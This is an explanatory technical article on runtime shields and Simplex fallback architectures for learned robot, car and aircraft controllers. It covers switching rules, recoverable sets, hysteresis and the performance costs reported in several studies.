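# Performance costs of runtime shields and Simplex fallback architectures for learned controllers

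## What a safety override does and how its cost is counted

A controller is the program that reads the sensors of a robot, aircraft, car or other machine and issues its commands many times a second. Engineers now build many controllers with machine learning. These learned controllers, usually neural networks, often perform better than hand-designed ones, but engineers can rarely prove them safe. Runtime assurance lets engineers use them anyway. The learned controller runs the machine, and a simpler mechanism, the override, steps in when an action would leave no way to keep the machine safe. The override may replace the action, correct it, or remove it from the available choices in advance.

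A safety override sometimes acts when nothing was about to go wrong, and the cautious behaviour it imposes is usually slower than the behaviour it replaces. It also takes computing time and a good deal of engineering. How large these costs appear depends partly on the design and partly on what the protected machine is compared with.

### Why engineers override instead of proving safety

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) cites commercial aviation's threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure, which is about one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would need more than 100,000 years in the air to fly that long, so test flights alone cannot show that a system meets the threshold. Formal proof cannot yet show it either. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still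 describes complete verification of realistic learned systems as out of reach.

With an override, engineers can guarantee safety by verifying only the override, which is smaller than the learned controller. The guarantee holds whatever the learned controller proposes, provided that the engineers' model of the machine is right. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this proof gets no harder as the learned controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it after every change to that controller. They also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the learned controller itself.

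The second controller has to be different in kind from the learned one. Voting among several copies of the learned controller would not give the same protection, because the copies share design errors. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) made this objection about ordinary software, and *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes it about learned components. The second controller may perform worse, as long as it meets the safety requirement. Sha and colleagues compared it to the oxygen mask in an airliner, which can stand in for the pressurised air system because it also keeps the passengers alive.

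### One control step

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. It consists of a learned controller, a verified fallback controller, and a switching rule that selects one of them at every control step.

Suppose a car is 27.5 metres from a wall, heading towards it at 20 metres per second, and can brake at up to 8 m/s². The fallback controller's only action is to brake as hard as possible. A car travelling at speed v with deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, which here is 400/16, or 25 metres.

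The learned controller now proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s² for the next tenth of a second. The switching rule calculates that this would leave the car about 25.5 metres from the wall, moving at 20.3 m/s. Full braking from that speed takes 25.8 metres, so the car would no longer have room to stop. The rule therefore rejects the proposal, and the fallback brakes at once, stopping the car 2.5 metres short of the wall. If the learned controller had proposed to coast, the car would have ended the step 25.5 metres from the wall with a stopping distance of 25 metres, and the rule would have passed the command through unchanged.

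Two sets of states matter here. The safe set contains every state that satisfies the safety requirement now, which for this car means every state in which it has not hit the wall. The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback controller can keep the car in the safe set from then on, which means those where the stopping distance is no longer than the distance to the wall. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, an example from Hobbs and colleagues, is in the safe set but not in the recoverable set. (They call the first the constraint set and the second the safe set, so the term "safe set" changes meaning from paper to paper.)

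The switching rule has to hand control to the fallback before the car leaves the recoverable set, because after that the car will crash whatever the fallback does. The size of that set depends on both the car and the fallback. A fallback that could steer around the wall as well as brake would have a larger recoverable set, so the learned controller could stay in control in more states.

Engineers seldom know the recoverable set exactly, so they deliberately underestimate it. A designer who allows for a wet road and assumes braking at only 4 m/s² gets a stopping distance of 50 metres, and on a dry road the override then steps in at twice the necessary distance. Intervening when the learned controller's action would have been safe is called conservatism. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) states formally that the actions a check can verify as safe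 are a subset of the safe actions. A sound check may therefore reject a harmless action but never passes a harmful one.

### Where the idea came from

In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed Simplex to let factories and defence systems install new control programs without stopping work or having to trust the new code. In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the control software and inserted any bugs they liked. Their changes could improve the control but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the same design to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

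Later work usually cites Sha's 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) sums up its wider idea as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha (2008), *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates this with a sorting program for which engineers have verified a slow routine but cannot verify a fast one. The program lets the fast routine rearrange the list but not alter its items, then checks the result. If the result is wrong or late, the program runs the slow routine, so the output is always correct and usually fast.

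Control commands are harder to check than sorting results, because often nobody can tell whether a steering command is the right one. Sha instead uses a weaker check that engineers can carry out, which is whether the command would leave the machine in a state that the simple controller can handle. If it would, the system accepts the command. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can stabilise.

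The term "shield" comes separately from chip design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed attaching a small, automatically generated circuit to a hardware design too complex to verify. The circuit would correct the design's output only when necessary and as little as possible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; formally published in 2018) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The method computes the shield in advance from a safety specification and a coarse model of the surroundings. The model lets the shield intervene early, for example by slowing a car long before it reaches a cliff.

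### Switching, correcting and blocking

Overrides take three main forms, illustrated here with the car at 27.5 metres. Switching, the Simplex method, replaces the proposal to accelerate at 3 m/s² with full braking. A safety filter changes the proposal only as much as safety requires. Here it would cut the acceleration to just under 2 m/s², the most that still leaves room to stop after the step. Filters usually find this value by solving a small optimization problem, often using a barrier function, which expresses the limit on the state as a limit on the command. A blocking shield removes unsafe options before the learned controller chooses. If the options are accelerating, coasting and braking, the shield removes accelerating.

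Krasowski and colleagues call the three forms action replacement, action projection and action masking. The boundaries between them are loose in practice. Alshiekh and colleagues describe shields that act before the controller chooses an action and shields that correct the action afterwards. Zheng and colleagues suggest combining methods, handling small violations action by action and switching fully to the fallback for serious ones.

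The correction disturbs the car far less than full braking does in this step, but it leaves the car at the edge of the recoverable set, where the next step will probably need correcting too. Such rapid on-and-off intervention, called chattering, wears out machinery and makes motion jerky. A comparison of the three forms therefore has to cover more than one step.

### The costs

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) compares overrides by how strong their guarantees are, how conservative they are, how much computing they need, and how much analysis their certification takes. The guarantee is the benefit, and the other three are costs. Training adds another cost when the controller learns with the override in place.

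*Lost task performance*, the most direct measure, is the difference in speed, reward or completed work between the machine with the override and a chosen baseline.

*Interventions* are easier to count but also easier to misread. The intervention rate may be per step, per hour or per mission. At ten control steps a second, an override that acts in one step out of a thousand acts 36 times an hour. Utilization is the share of running time in which the learned controller is in command. It doesn't show how many interruptions there were, since ten one-second interruptions and one ten-second interruption give the same utilization.

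*Computing delay* matters because a check gives no protection unless it finishes before the next command is due. The system therefore has to be designed for the check's worst-case time rather than its average. In Jäger and colleagues' 2026 work on a mobile robot, the check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, nearly 150 times as long. Even the worst case used less than a tenth of the control period.

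*Design effort* falls mostly before deployment. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, ran 1,190,700 simulations to estimate the recoverable set of one simple fallback controller for a parcel-delivery robot. The estimate implied that the robot would never stray more than 0.681 metres from its path under the fallback. In later tests it strayed 0.936 metres, because sharp corners produced situations that the simulations had not covered. That was still within the one-metre safety limit, but it shows that even this many simulations did not guarantee the estimated bound.

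An override leads to *harder training* because the learner proposes one action and the machine carries out another, so designers must choose which one the learner should treat as the cause of the reward. The override also changes which actions the learner gets to try. Krasowski and colleagues note that correction concentrates experience at the boundary of the permitted actions, and that a fixed fallback makes the fallback action occur more often than the learner would have chosen it. Blocking does not change how the learner explores within the permitted actions.

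### Adding the costs up

For a machine that switches between two controllers, a short formula combines the running costs:

J = (1 − f)·J_L + f·J_F − n·c

J is the performance of the protected machine. J_L is the performance of the learned controller while it is in command, and J_F is the same for the fallback controller. The machine spends a share f of its time in fallback, so utilization is 1 − f. It switches to the fallback n times per hour, and c is the performance lost in each switch, for instance through braking and getting back up to speed.

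A hypothetical delivery robot handles 100 parcels an hour under its learned controller and 40 under its fallback. It spends 4% of its time in fallback and switches six times an hour, losing half a parcel of throughput each time. Its overall throughput is 0.96 × 100 + 0.04 × 40 − 6 × 0.5, or 94.6 parcels an hour. The slower fallback accounts for 2.4 of the 5.4 parcels lost each hour. Switching accounts for the other 3, which an engineer would miss by looking only at the learned controller's 96% utilization.

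A reported cost is hard to interpret without knowing what it was compared with. The figure of 5.4 assumes that the unprotected robot never crashes. If it instead crashes once in 100 hours, and each crash loses the equivalent of 2,000 parcels in repairs and lost work, it loses an average of 20 parcels an hour and nets only 80. An override that prevents every crash would then bring a net gain of 14.6 parcels an hour. The two break even at one crash in about 370 hours. The override lowers average net output if crashes are rarer than that and raises it if they are more frequent.

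The real delivery robot shows the same dependence. On a gently curving track in simulation, Jäger and colleagues measured an average speed of 0.544 metres per second for the learned controller alone and 0.543 with the override, so the override barely slowed the robot. On a square track with sharp corners, the learned controller alone averaged 0.730 metres per second but strayed up to 1.375 metres from its path, well over the safety limit. With the override, the robot stayed within 0.708 metres of its path and averaged 0.492 metres per second, almost exactly the fallback's own speed of 0.490. The override removed nearly all of the learned controller's speed advantage, but the speed of the learned controller alone is a doubtful baseline because that controller broke the safety limit.

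The paper attributes the performance loss to a small estimate of the recoverable set and a rule that kept the fallback in command for at least 12.45 seconds after each switch. The fallback was also deliberately capped at 0.5 metres per second. A well-tuned conventional controller, which was at least as fast as the learned one, covered the same square track at 0.949 metres per second and never strayed more than 0.734 metres from it.

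### What the formula leaves out

Some omissions are easy to repair. Engineers can spread the one-off design effort over the machine's working life and count any crashes that happen despite the override as a further loss. The terms f and n also depend on each other. If each switch brings a wait of 12.45 seconds, as on the delivery robot, six switches an hour put the machine in fallback at least 2.1% of the time.

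The formula's most serious omission is that the override changes which states the learned controller encounters. The formula treats J_L as a fixed property of that controller that can be measured once without the override. Jäger and colleagues also tested a deliberately undertrained controller, and its results show how misleading this can be. On the curved track, it averaged 0.784 metres per second alone, the fallback averaged 0.498, and the two together averaged 0.589. If switching itself caused no loss of speed, the formula would put the robot in fallback for 68% of the time. But the undertrained controller averaged 0.784 while straying as far as 2.875 metres from the path, in places where the override would never have left it in control. Its speed close to the path cannot be determined from that run.

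The combined system can also perform worse than the two controllers' separate averages suggest. When a cautious fallback hands back command, the learned controller may start at low speed in a situation it rarely met in training, and do worse than its average. The fallback tends to take over in the hardest places, so its average over a whole route may overstate how well it performs there. J therefore has to be measured with the two controllers running together, since separate runs give at best a rough forecast.

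## The rule that decides when the fallback takes control

In the cost formula above, the share of time spent in fallback and the number of switches both depend on the switching rule. If the rule acts too late, the machine crashes, and if it acts too early, the machine loses performance needlessly. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that engineers have to design the rule for each system, so there is no standard rule with a standard cost.

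### Predict, test, then pass or override

In its basic form, the rule goes through four steps in every control period:

1. Read the machine's current state and the action that the learned controller proposes.
2. Use a model of the machine to predict the state that this action would lead to.
3. Test whether the predicted state lies in the recoverable set.
4. If it does, pass the action to the machine. If it doesn't, let the fallback choose the action.

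*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof that this rule keeps the machine safe. A recoverable set must contain no unsafe state, and whenever the fallback acts from a state in the set, the next state must also be in the set. If the machine is in the set now, its next state will be too, either because the rule checked that state before passing the proposed action or because the fallback acted, which keeps the machine in the set by definition. The same argument applies to every later step. The proof requires a correct model and a machine that starts inside the set.

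Some rules skip the prediction and use only the current state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) calculates the largest change that any action could cause in one control period and shrinks the recoverable set by that amount. The fallback takes over as soon as the machine leaves the smaller set. This check takes little computation but is more cautious, because the margin must cover the worst possible action. If the car from the previous section can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², such a rule would trigger braking at 27.5 metres even when the learned controller proposed to coast, which would have been safe.

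The extra caution can still have little effect on performance. In a 50-second simulation of 15 robots moving as a flock, the fallback had control for an average of 2.47% of the time. The robots avoided every collision and settled into formation after about 18 seconds, compared with about 40 without the override.

A cruder rule triggers the fallback at a fixed distance from the safety boundary. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) simulated a six-rotor drone that had to stay inside a box of permitted airspace. Its fallback cut the motors and opened a parachute, so every false alarm ended a mission unnecessarily. They set the random wind so that the unprotected drone left the box on about a quarter of its flights. The baseline rule opened the parachute whenever the drone came within a set distance of the edge. A second rule, trained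 by reinforcement learning, also used the drone's velocity and the wind, and gave a consistently better trade-off between staying in the box and avoiding deployments. A fixed distance treats a drone flying along the edge the same as one flying straight at it, so it has to be large enough for the second case.

### Why the rule tests for recoverable states

A more obvious rule would be to look ahead for a crash and switch to the fallback only on finding one. Miller and colleagues show that this popular approach can fail, using an example with three states: start, middle and crash. At start, the fallback keeps the machine there, while the learned controller moves it to middle. From middle, both controllers lead to crash.

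The middle state is not itself unsafe, so a rule that checks one step ahead for a crash allows the learned controller's action. After that, nothing can prevent the crash. Looking two steps ahead would solve this case, but any fixed horizon would fail if there were enough states between middle and crash. The car has the same problem. If it is 24 metres from the wall at 20 m/s and coasts for a second, it will still be 4 metres from the wall, so a one-second lookahead finds no collision. But the car needs 25 metres to stop, so it is already too late to brake.

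Testing for recoverable states fixes this, but it can also block a learned controller that is safe. In a second example, Miller and colleagues change one transition so that the learned controller moves the machine from middle back to start. The fallback still crashes from middle, so the recoverable set contains only start. The rule therefore rejects the learned controller's proposal at every step, and utilization is zero, even though the learned controller on its own would have moved between start and middle forever without crashing.

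Some of this loss comes from the limits of the fallback, not from a badly designed rule. Allowing the move to middle is safe only if the learned controller can be relied on to come back, and the override is meant to avoid relying on it. Engineers could recover the lost performance without that trust by building a fallback that can also return from middle. Both states would then be recoverable, and the rule would never need to intervene.

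### Simulation, reachability and learned rules compared

Miller and colleagues compared three switching rules in simulated vehicles. The simulation rule simulates the vehicle under the learned controller and switches to the fallback if the predicted path enters a forbidden region. The reachability rule applies the same test to a set containing every path the vehicle might take, given uncertainty about its current state. The third rule is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to choose between the two controllers.

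The network earned one point for every time step without the fallback and a large penalty for entering an unsafe state. The size of the penalty comes from a theorem. If rewards are at most r per step and each later step counts for γ times the one before, no run can earn more than r/(1 − γ) in total. A penalty of r/(γⁿ(1 − γ)) outweighs that total even when the crash comes as late as step n. With the paper's γ of 0.995 and runs of 400 steps, the penalty is roughly 1,500 times the reward for one step. Any policy that crashes therefore scores below zero, and the best policy is safe whenever a safe one exists. The theorem covers only the optimal policy, which training may not find. In practice, the researchers chose among trained networks that had been safe in testing, which is weaker evidence than a proof.

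The scenarios ranged from a car following another at constant speed to four aircraft flying in formation behind a leader. Hand-written controllers stood in for the learned controller. The table gives the range over three starting conditions, except for the formation, which has only one. *RTAEval* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper on testing such rules, defines time to collision as the time until impact if no vehicle changes course. The table shows its smallest value in a run, and a negative value means the vehicle broke the safety requirement.

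| Scenario | Rule | Utilization (%) | Decision time (ms) | Smallest time to collision (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | Simulation | 65.8–69.8 | 0.9–1.0 | −576 to 335 |
| | Reachability | 12.1–18.8 | 4.9–11.0 | −19,000 to 617 |
| | Learned | 54.3–72.2 | 3.6–3.9 | 617 to 680 |
| Turning vehicles | Simulation | 65–69 | 6.8–7.2 | 111 to 122 |
| | Reachability | 19.9–35.6 | 37.5–39.9 | 153 to 179 |
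| | Learned | 48.3–53.3 | 3.3–3.6 | 86 to 104 |
| Turning vehicles with an obstacle | Simulation | 51.3–51.6 | 26.7–28.2 | 34 to 62 |
| | Reachability | 76.4–77.9 | 91.5–97.2 | 32 to 76 |
| | Learned | 48.8–54.0 | 3.4–3.7 | 179 to 208 |
| Aircraft near ground and buildings | Simulation | 66.2 | 361–375 | 373 to 374 |
| | Reachability | 64.6–66.2 | 178–193 | 482 to 530 |
| | Learned | 86–89 | 3.3–3.8 | 639 to 667 |
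| Formation of four followers | Reachability | 53.8 | 876 | 0.95 |
| | Learned | 46.7 | 6.2 | 212 |

The learned rule did best in the aircraft scenario, where it had the highest utilization and the widest safety margin and was about 50 times faster than reachability. It was also the only rule with no safety violation in any scenario. But reachability had higher utilization in the obstacle and formation scenarios, which the paper attributes to training that produced a safe but suboptimal policy. With turning vehicles and no obstacle, the simulation rule had higher utilization and a slightly longer time to collision than the learned rule.

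All three safety violations in the table occurred in car following, and they are hard to explain. The paper attributes such failures to rules that test for unsafe states instead of unrecoverable ones. The simulation and reachability rules did this in the other scenarios, where the recoverable set was too hard to compute. In car following, however, the researchers had computed the recoverable set and used it. The violations may have occurred because some runs started outside the set, where the proof does not apply. In a further test of 100 randomized runs per scenario, neither reachability nor the learned rule had any violations.

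That test also shows that utilization can be a poor measure of performance. When the researchers rewarded the learned rule for keeping the follower in a target zone behind the leader, its utilization in car following fell from 65.3% to 5.6%. The fallback was apparently better at this task than the learned controller, so a rule that maximized utilization would have put the worse controller in charge most of the time.

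### Checking a plan instead of a set

Computing a recoverable set in advance is often the hardest part of the design. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) avoids this step by always keeping one safe plan in reserve. Its fallback controller does not have to be verified and may even be faulty.

At each step, the learned controller proposes a command. The fallback then builds a plan that begins with this command and ends in a state where the machine can stay safe forever, such as parked at the roadside. A verified checker simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the checker stores it in place of the old one, and the machine carries out the proposed command. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the machine carries out the next command in the stored plan.

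For the car, each plan would be the proposed action for a tenth of a second, followed by full braking. At 27.5 metres, a plan that starts with acceleration would send the car into the wall, so the checker rejects it and the car follows the stored plan, which is to brake. The basic rule gives the same outcome. Simulating one plan successfully proves that a state is recoverable, so nobody needs to map all the other states.

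The machine stays safe as long as it starts with a safe plan and the checker never accepts an unsafe one. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that if the fallback always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the checker always accepts it, the override never blocks a command that the machine could have recovered from. Unnecessary interventions therefore come from a fallback that misses a safe plan or a checker that is too strict or too slow.

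In simulated tests of the method, robots started around a circle and swapped sides. With 12 robots, the checker rejected the proposed plan 10 times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, against a required minimum of 1.7. In a seven-robot version with uncertain sensors or disturbances, the checks took about 1.5 to 2 milliseconds.

The second test used a detailed simulation of F-16 aircraft flying towards each other across a circle. The fallback was a set of collision-avoidance neural networks designed for two aircraft and adapted here to larger groups. The checker required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

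| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone (feet) | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 | 1,602 |
| 4 | 5,342 | 1,600 |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 |

The four-aircraft case shows the effect on performance most clearly. Both systems were safe, but the networks alone sent the aircraft far off their direct routes, while Black-Box Simplex changed the routes only as much as needed to keep the required separation. In a seven-aircraft case, where the networks alone let aircraft come within 277 feet of each other, the researchers also lowered the required separation to 1,000 and then 500 feet. The aircraft flew closer each time without colliding, and the researchers didn't have to retrain the networks.

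A margin of half a foot between 15 fighter aircraft was possible only because the checker's model matched the simulation exactly. The method can allow for errors by checking a range of possible outcomes, as in the robot test, but then engineers have to know how large the errors might be.

### A certified region on a real robot

The 2026 study by Jäger and colleagues shows what happens when the model is slightly wrong. Its delivery robot had to stay within one metre of its path and made a control decision every 50 milliseconds. The researchers proved in advance which states the fallback could bring the robot back from, so that the switching rule would have little to calculate while the robot was moving.

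The proof describes the robot's state by two numbers, its distance from the path and the angle between its heading and the path. The first stage finds a small region around the path in which the fallback always steers the robot back towards the path, however the path bends within the range of curvature considered. The second stage divides the remaining states into cells. For each cell and each narrow range of curvature, a program computes a tube containing every course the robot could take under the fallback over the next 3.5 seconds. If the tube stays within one metre of the path and ends in the small region, the program certifies the cell. Otherwise it splits the cell and tries again, up to a fixed limit.

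Certifying one configuration of the fallback took about 100 minutes on a laptop. The researchers searched 24 configurations, or about 40 hours of computing at that rate, and kept two. One drove at up to 1 metre per second and could recover from more states than the other, which drove at up to 1.5 metres per second. While the robot is running, the switching rule estimates the curvature of the path ahead and looks up which cells are certified for that curvature. It passes the learned controller's action if at least one fallback could recover from the predicted state.

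The first tests used the same simplified equations as the proof. The researchers reversed the steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 simulated runs, and the rule looked one control step ahead. The robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres from the path, so the guarantee held. Having two fallbacks also allowed a later takeover, at an average of 0.439 metres from the path, compared with 0.406 and 0.392 metres with each fallback alone.

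The guarantee did not hold under more realistic conditions. The next table shows how far the robot strayed on circular paths, both in a simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise and in physical tests. The simulator results cover each fallback separately, and the physical results also cover the two together.

| Steps predicted | Time ahead (s) | Largest deviation in the simulator (m) | Largest deviation on the robot (m) | Safety violations on the robot |
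|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 3.28 | 11.44 | 27 in 48 interventions |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.22 | 2.31 | 36 in 58 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 1.11 | 3 in 129 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0 in 70 |

The proof assumes the robot carries out each command instantly and without slipping. A real robot takes time to change speed and direction, so it can already be leaving the recoverable set when a one-step prediction still places it inside. The fallback is then no longer guaranteed to bring it back, which is how a robot with a one-metre limit ended up more than 11 metres off its path.

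Predicting further ahead makes the rule act sooner. The rule predicts where the robot would be if it kept up the proposed action for, say, half a second, and intervenes if that state is not recoverable. This differs from the longer lookahead that Miller and colleagues criticize, because the test is still for recoverable states. But the extra steps are a margin found by trial and error, and the proof does not establish how many are enough. In simulation, 10 steps seemed to be enough. On the physical robot, 10 steps were enough for each fallback separately, but with both fallbacks the robot broke the limit on two of the three circles. This happened when control passed directly to the faster fallback during a recovery. Only 15 steps kept the robot safe in every configuration.

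The researchers then let a neural network drive the robot along an outdoor track. They had trained the network to imitate a person steering by hand, and set the rule to look 12 steps ahead. Over three runs, the fallback took control three times, for 1.05 seconds at most, and the robot stayed within 0.411 metres of its path. The count excludes interventions at the start and end of each run, which the researchers attributed to jumps in the path data.

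These results are encouraging about performance loss, but they come from only three runs. The robot never came close to the one-metre limit, so the runs provide little evidence about whether 12 steps would be enough in a serious failure. The study also does not report the network's speed when it drives alone, so the performance lost to the three interventions is unknown.

The rule took at most 4.13 milliseconds per decision across 81,749 decisions in the circular tests. It could be this fast because the researchers had finished the slow calculations before the robot set off. The reachability rule in Miller and colleagues' formation scenario computed its sets during operation and took 876 milliseconds per decision.

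### What sets the margin

How early a rule intervenes depends on three things: the errors it allows for in its model and sensors, how far its recoverable set falls short of the true one, and how far ahead it predicts. For a car coasting towards a wall, they combine into one distance:

D = v²/(2a) + v·T + e

The fallback takes over when the car is D metres from the wall. D depends on the car's speed v, the braking strength a that the engineers assume, the prediction horizon T, and an allowance e for error in the measured position.

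At 20 m/s, with the true braking strength of 8 m/s², a horizon of a tenth of a second and no position error, D is 27 metres. If the engineers instead assume braking at only 7 m/s², predict half a second ahead and allow one metre for position error, D rises to 39.6 metres. The longer horizon adds 8 of the extra 12.6 metres, the cautious braking figure 3.6 and the position error 1. The shares change with speed. At 30 m/s, the cautious braking figure would add 8 metres.

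The margin is wasted only if the errors it allows for do not occur, and engineers can rarely be sure of that in advance. They can also allow for the same error twice, for instance by assuming weak brakes and then lengthening the horizon in case the brakes are weak. On the delivery robot, the horizon had to make up for everything the proof left out. Jäger and colleagues propose including wheel slip, delayed response and acceleration limits in the proof. That would probably shrink the certified region, but it should also allow a shorter horizon. No one has yet tested whether the robot would then intervene later overall.

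Better information can also reduce the margin, but it introduces errors of its own. The robot's rule uses nearby waypoints to estimate how sharply the path bends. If it uses only a few, noise in the data causes false alarms, but using many smooths out sharp corners and can make the rule miss a real danger. On the physical robot, the researchers used waypoints from a longer stretch of path to avoid false alarms, accepting some risk of reacting late at a sudden bend.

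## The fallback controller and the return of control

The switching rule determines when an intervention starts. The performance lost then depends on how well the fallback controller performs and how soon the learned controller regains control. In the earlier example of a robot that handles 100 parcels an hour under its learned controller and 40 under its fallback, each intervention lasts 24 seconds and loses 0.9 parcels. If the fallback instead kept control until the end of an eight-hour shift, a single intervention two hours in would lose about 360 parcels.

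### What a fallback can do

In *SOTER on ROS*, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) gave simulated robots a different fallback for each hazard. A drone whose route passes too close to a wall flies back to the middle of its area. A ground robot with a low battery drives to its charger. If its route leads out of the permitted area, it skips that destination and goes on to the next, leaving part of the job undone. When two robots head for the same spot, one waits until the other has finished, which causes only a small delay.

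Some systems leave engineers little choice of fallback controller. An artificial pancreas cannot remove insulin from a patient, so its most cautious option is to switch off its pump. A solar installation is easier to protect because it can fall back on the ordinary voltage controller that would otherwise run it all day.

Simple controllers are easier to verify, which gives engineers a reason to choose a weak fallback. Jäger and colleagues (2025) used a basic path-following method for this reason, but they note that its simplicity also shrank the recoverable set and lengthened recovery. The override therefore had to take over earlier and keep control longer.

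### When to hand command back

According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), a controller in early Simplex systems that proposed an unrecoverable action lost command until somebody re-enabled it by hand. That probably suited the original purpose of testing new control software, where a takeover often meant a bug that an engineer had to fix. It suits a neural network less well, because a network may fail in one rare situation and be usable again a few seconds later.

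The opposite policy is to return control as soon as the switching rule would accept the learned controller's next action, which can cause chattering. Suppose a robot makes 20 control decisions a second and its learned controller keeps steering away from the path. At the edge of the recoverable set, the fallback takes over and steers inwards for one step. The robot is now just inside the edge, so the rule accepts the learned controller's next action, which takes the robot back to the edge. The fallback could take over ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour. At that rate, even a tiny loss per switch would dominate the cost formula.

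A single abrupt switch between controllers can also do harm. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Harstell et al., 2019) cites earlier work on a heart pacemaker whose two controllers set different rates. A sudden jump from 65 to 120 beats a minute can make the patient dizzy. In a car, passengers feel a similar jump as a jerk.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, which makes the condition for return stricter than the condition for takeover. Phan and colleagues did this for a small simulated rover that has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and needs 0.2 metres to stop from that speed. To the stopping distance they added 0.2 metres of clearance and a centimetre for gaps between the sensors, so the fallback takes over if the next step would leave an obstacle closer than 0.41 metres. The learned controller regains command only when the nearest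 obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The rover needs five control steps at top speed to cover the extra 0.4 metres, so another takeover cannot follow immediately.

For the artificial pancreas, the same researchers used a rule that simulates the learned controller ten steps ahead and returns control to it if none of those steps would trigger a takeover. The simulation may be wrong, but the switching rule still checks every real action, so a mistake leads to another takeover rather than an accident. Phan and colleagues conclude that the choice of return rule affects performance but not safety, as long as control never returns in a state where the switching rule would immediately take it away.

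A waiting time is simpler still. It also limits rapid switching between controllers, which can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. In 2025, Jäger and colleagues set their wait to 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery in their simulations of the recoverable set, so every intervention lasted at least that long. At the fallback's top speed of 0.5 metres per second, the robot covers 6.2 metres in that time. The straights on the square track were 7.5 and 10 metres long, so a takeover at one corner left the fallback in control for most of the way to the next. This helps explain why the protected robot was hardly faster than the fallback alone.

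Jäger and colleagues' 2026 system, which can also switch between two fallbacks, replaced the wait with a test of the robot's state. The test uses a number V that combines the robot's distance from the path with its heading error. Their proof centers on a small region around the path, made up of the states where V is at most c. The learned controller regains command once V falls to αc, where α is a fraction the engineers choose between 0 and 1. V grows with the square of the error, so with α at 0.25 the robot must be within half the region's width. The new rule probably helped keep outdoor interventions to about a second, but the fallback and the learned controller had also changed since 2025.

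Ramakrishna and colleagues mix the two controllers' commands instead of switching between them. On a model car, the steering command was a weighted average of the outputs of a neural network and a conventional image-processing program, and a reinforcement learning method adjusted the weights along the track. The car ran off the track 60% less often than with the network alone, and it drove faster. But blending makes safety harder to prove. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging their commands may send the car straight into it. The researchers recommend the method only for limits that a machine can break at some penalty. Neither controller on their car was a verified fallback. When each was tested in curves at 0.65 metres per second, the conventional program left the track ten times and the network eight times.

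### A surveillance drone with three overrides

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) gives the most detailed account of what returning control can save. SOTER is a programming framework in which engineers pair each unverified component of a robot with a verified one, and the software generates the rule for switching between them. The researchers used it to build a drone that patrols a simulated city with no wind and with fixed obstacles known in advance.

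The drone had three overrides. The first protected its flight control, which came from PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot that flies fast and tends to overshoot on sharp turns. Its fallback was a slower controller that the researchers generated with a tool for provably safe control. The second protected the route planner, a standard search algorithm into which the researchers had inserted bugs. The third monitored the battery and landed the drone if the charge might become too low to land safely later. All the unverified parts in the patrol were conventional software. The researchers also tested a machine-learned controller on a figure of eight, but only to show that it sometimes strayed dangerously.

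The switching rule runs at a fixed interval. It hands command to the fallback if any sequence of actions could take the drone out of the safe set within the next two intervals. Looking two intervals ahead ensures that the fallback acts at least once before the drone can leave the safe set. The learned controller regains command when the drone reaches an inner region, from which no controller could cause a crash within two intervals.

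A smaller inner region would reduce chattering but keep the fallback in control for longer. For flight control, Desai and colleagues made the region as large as possible, including every state in which the takeover test would not trigger. This favours utilization but leaves no gap between the two boundaries, so only the time between checks limits how fast the system can switch. The battery override had a wide gap, because once the drone had landed on a low battery, the normal mission could not resume until the charge was above 85%. A battery intervention could therefore end the mission, whereas one in flight control might last a few seconds.

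On a short course through four points, the drone averaged 10 seconds with the unverified autopilot alone, 14 with the override and 24 with the fallback alone. The autopilot sometimes hit obstacles when flying alone. Returning command to the autopilot avoided 10 of the 14 seconds that using the fallback throughout would have added.

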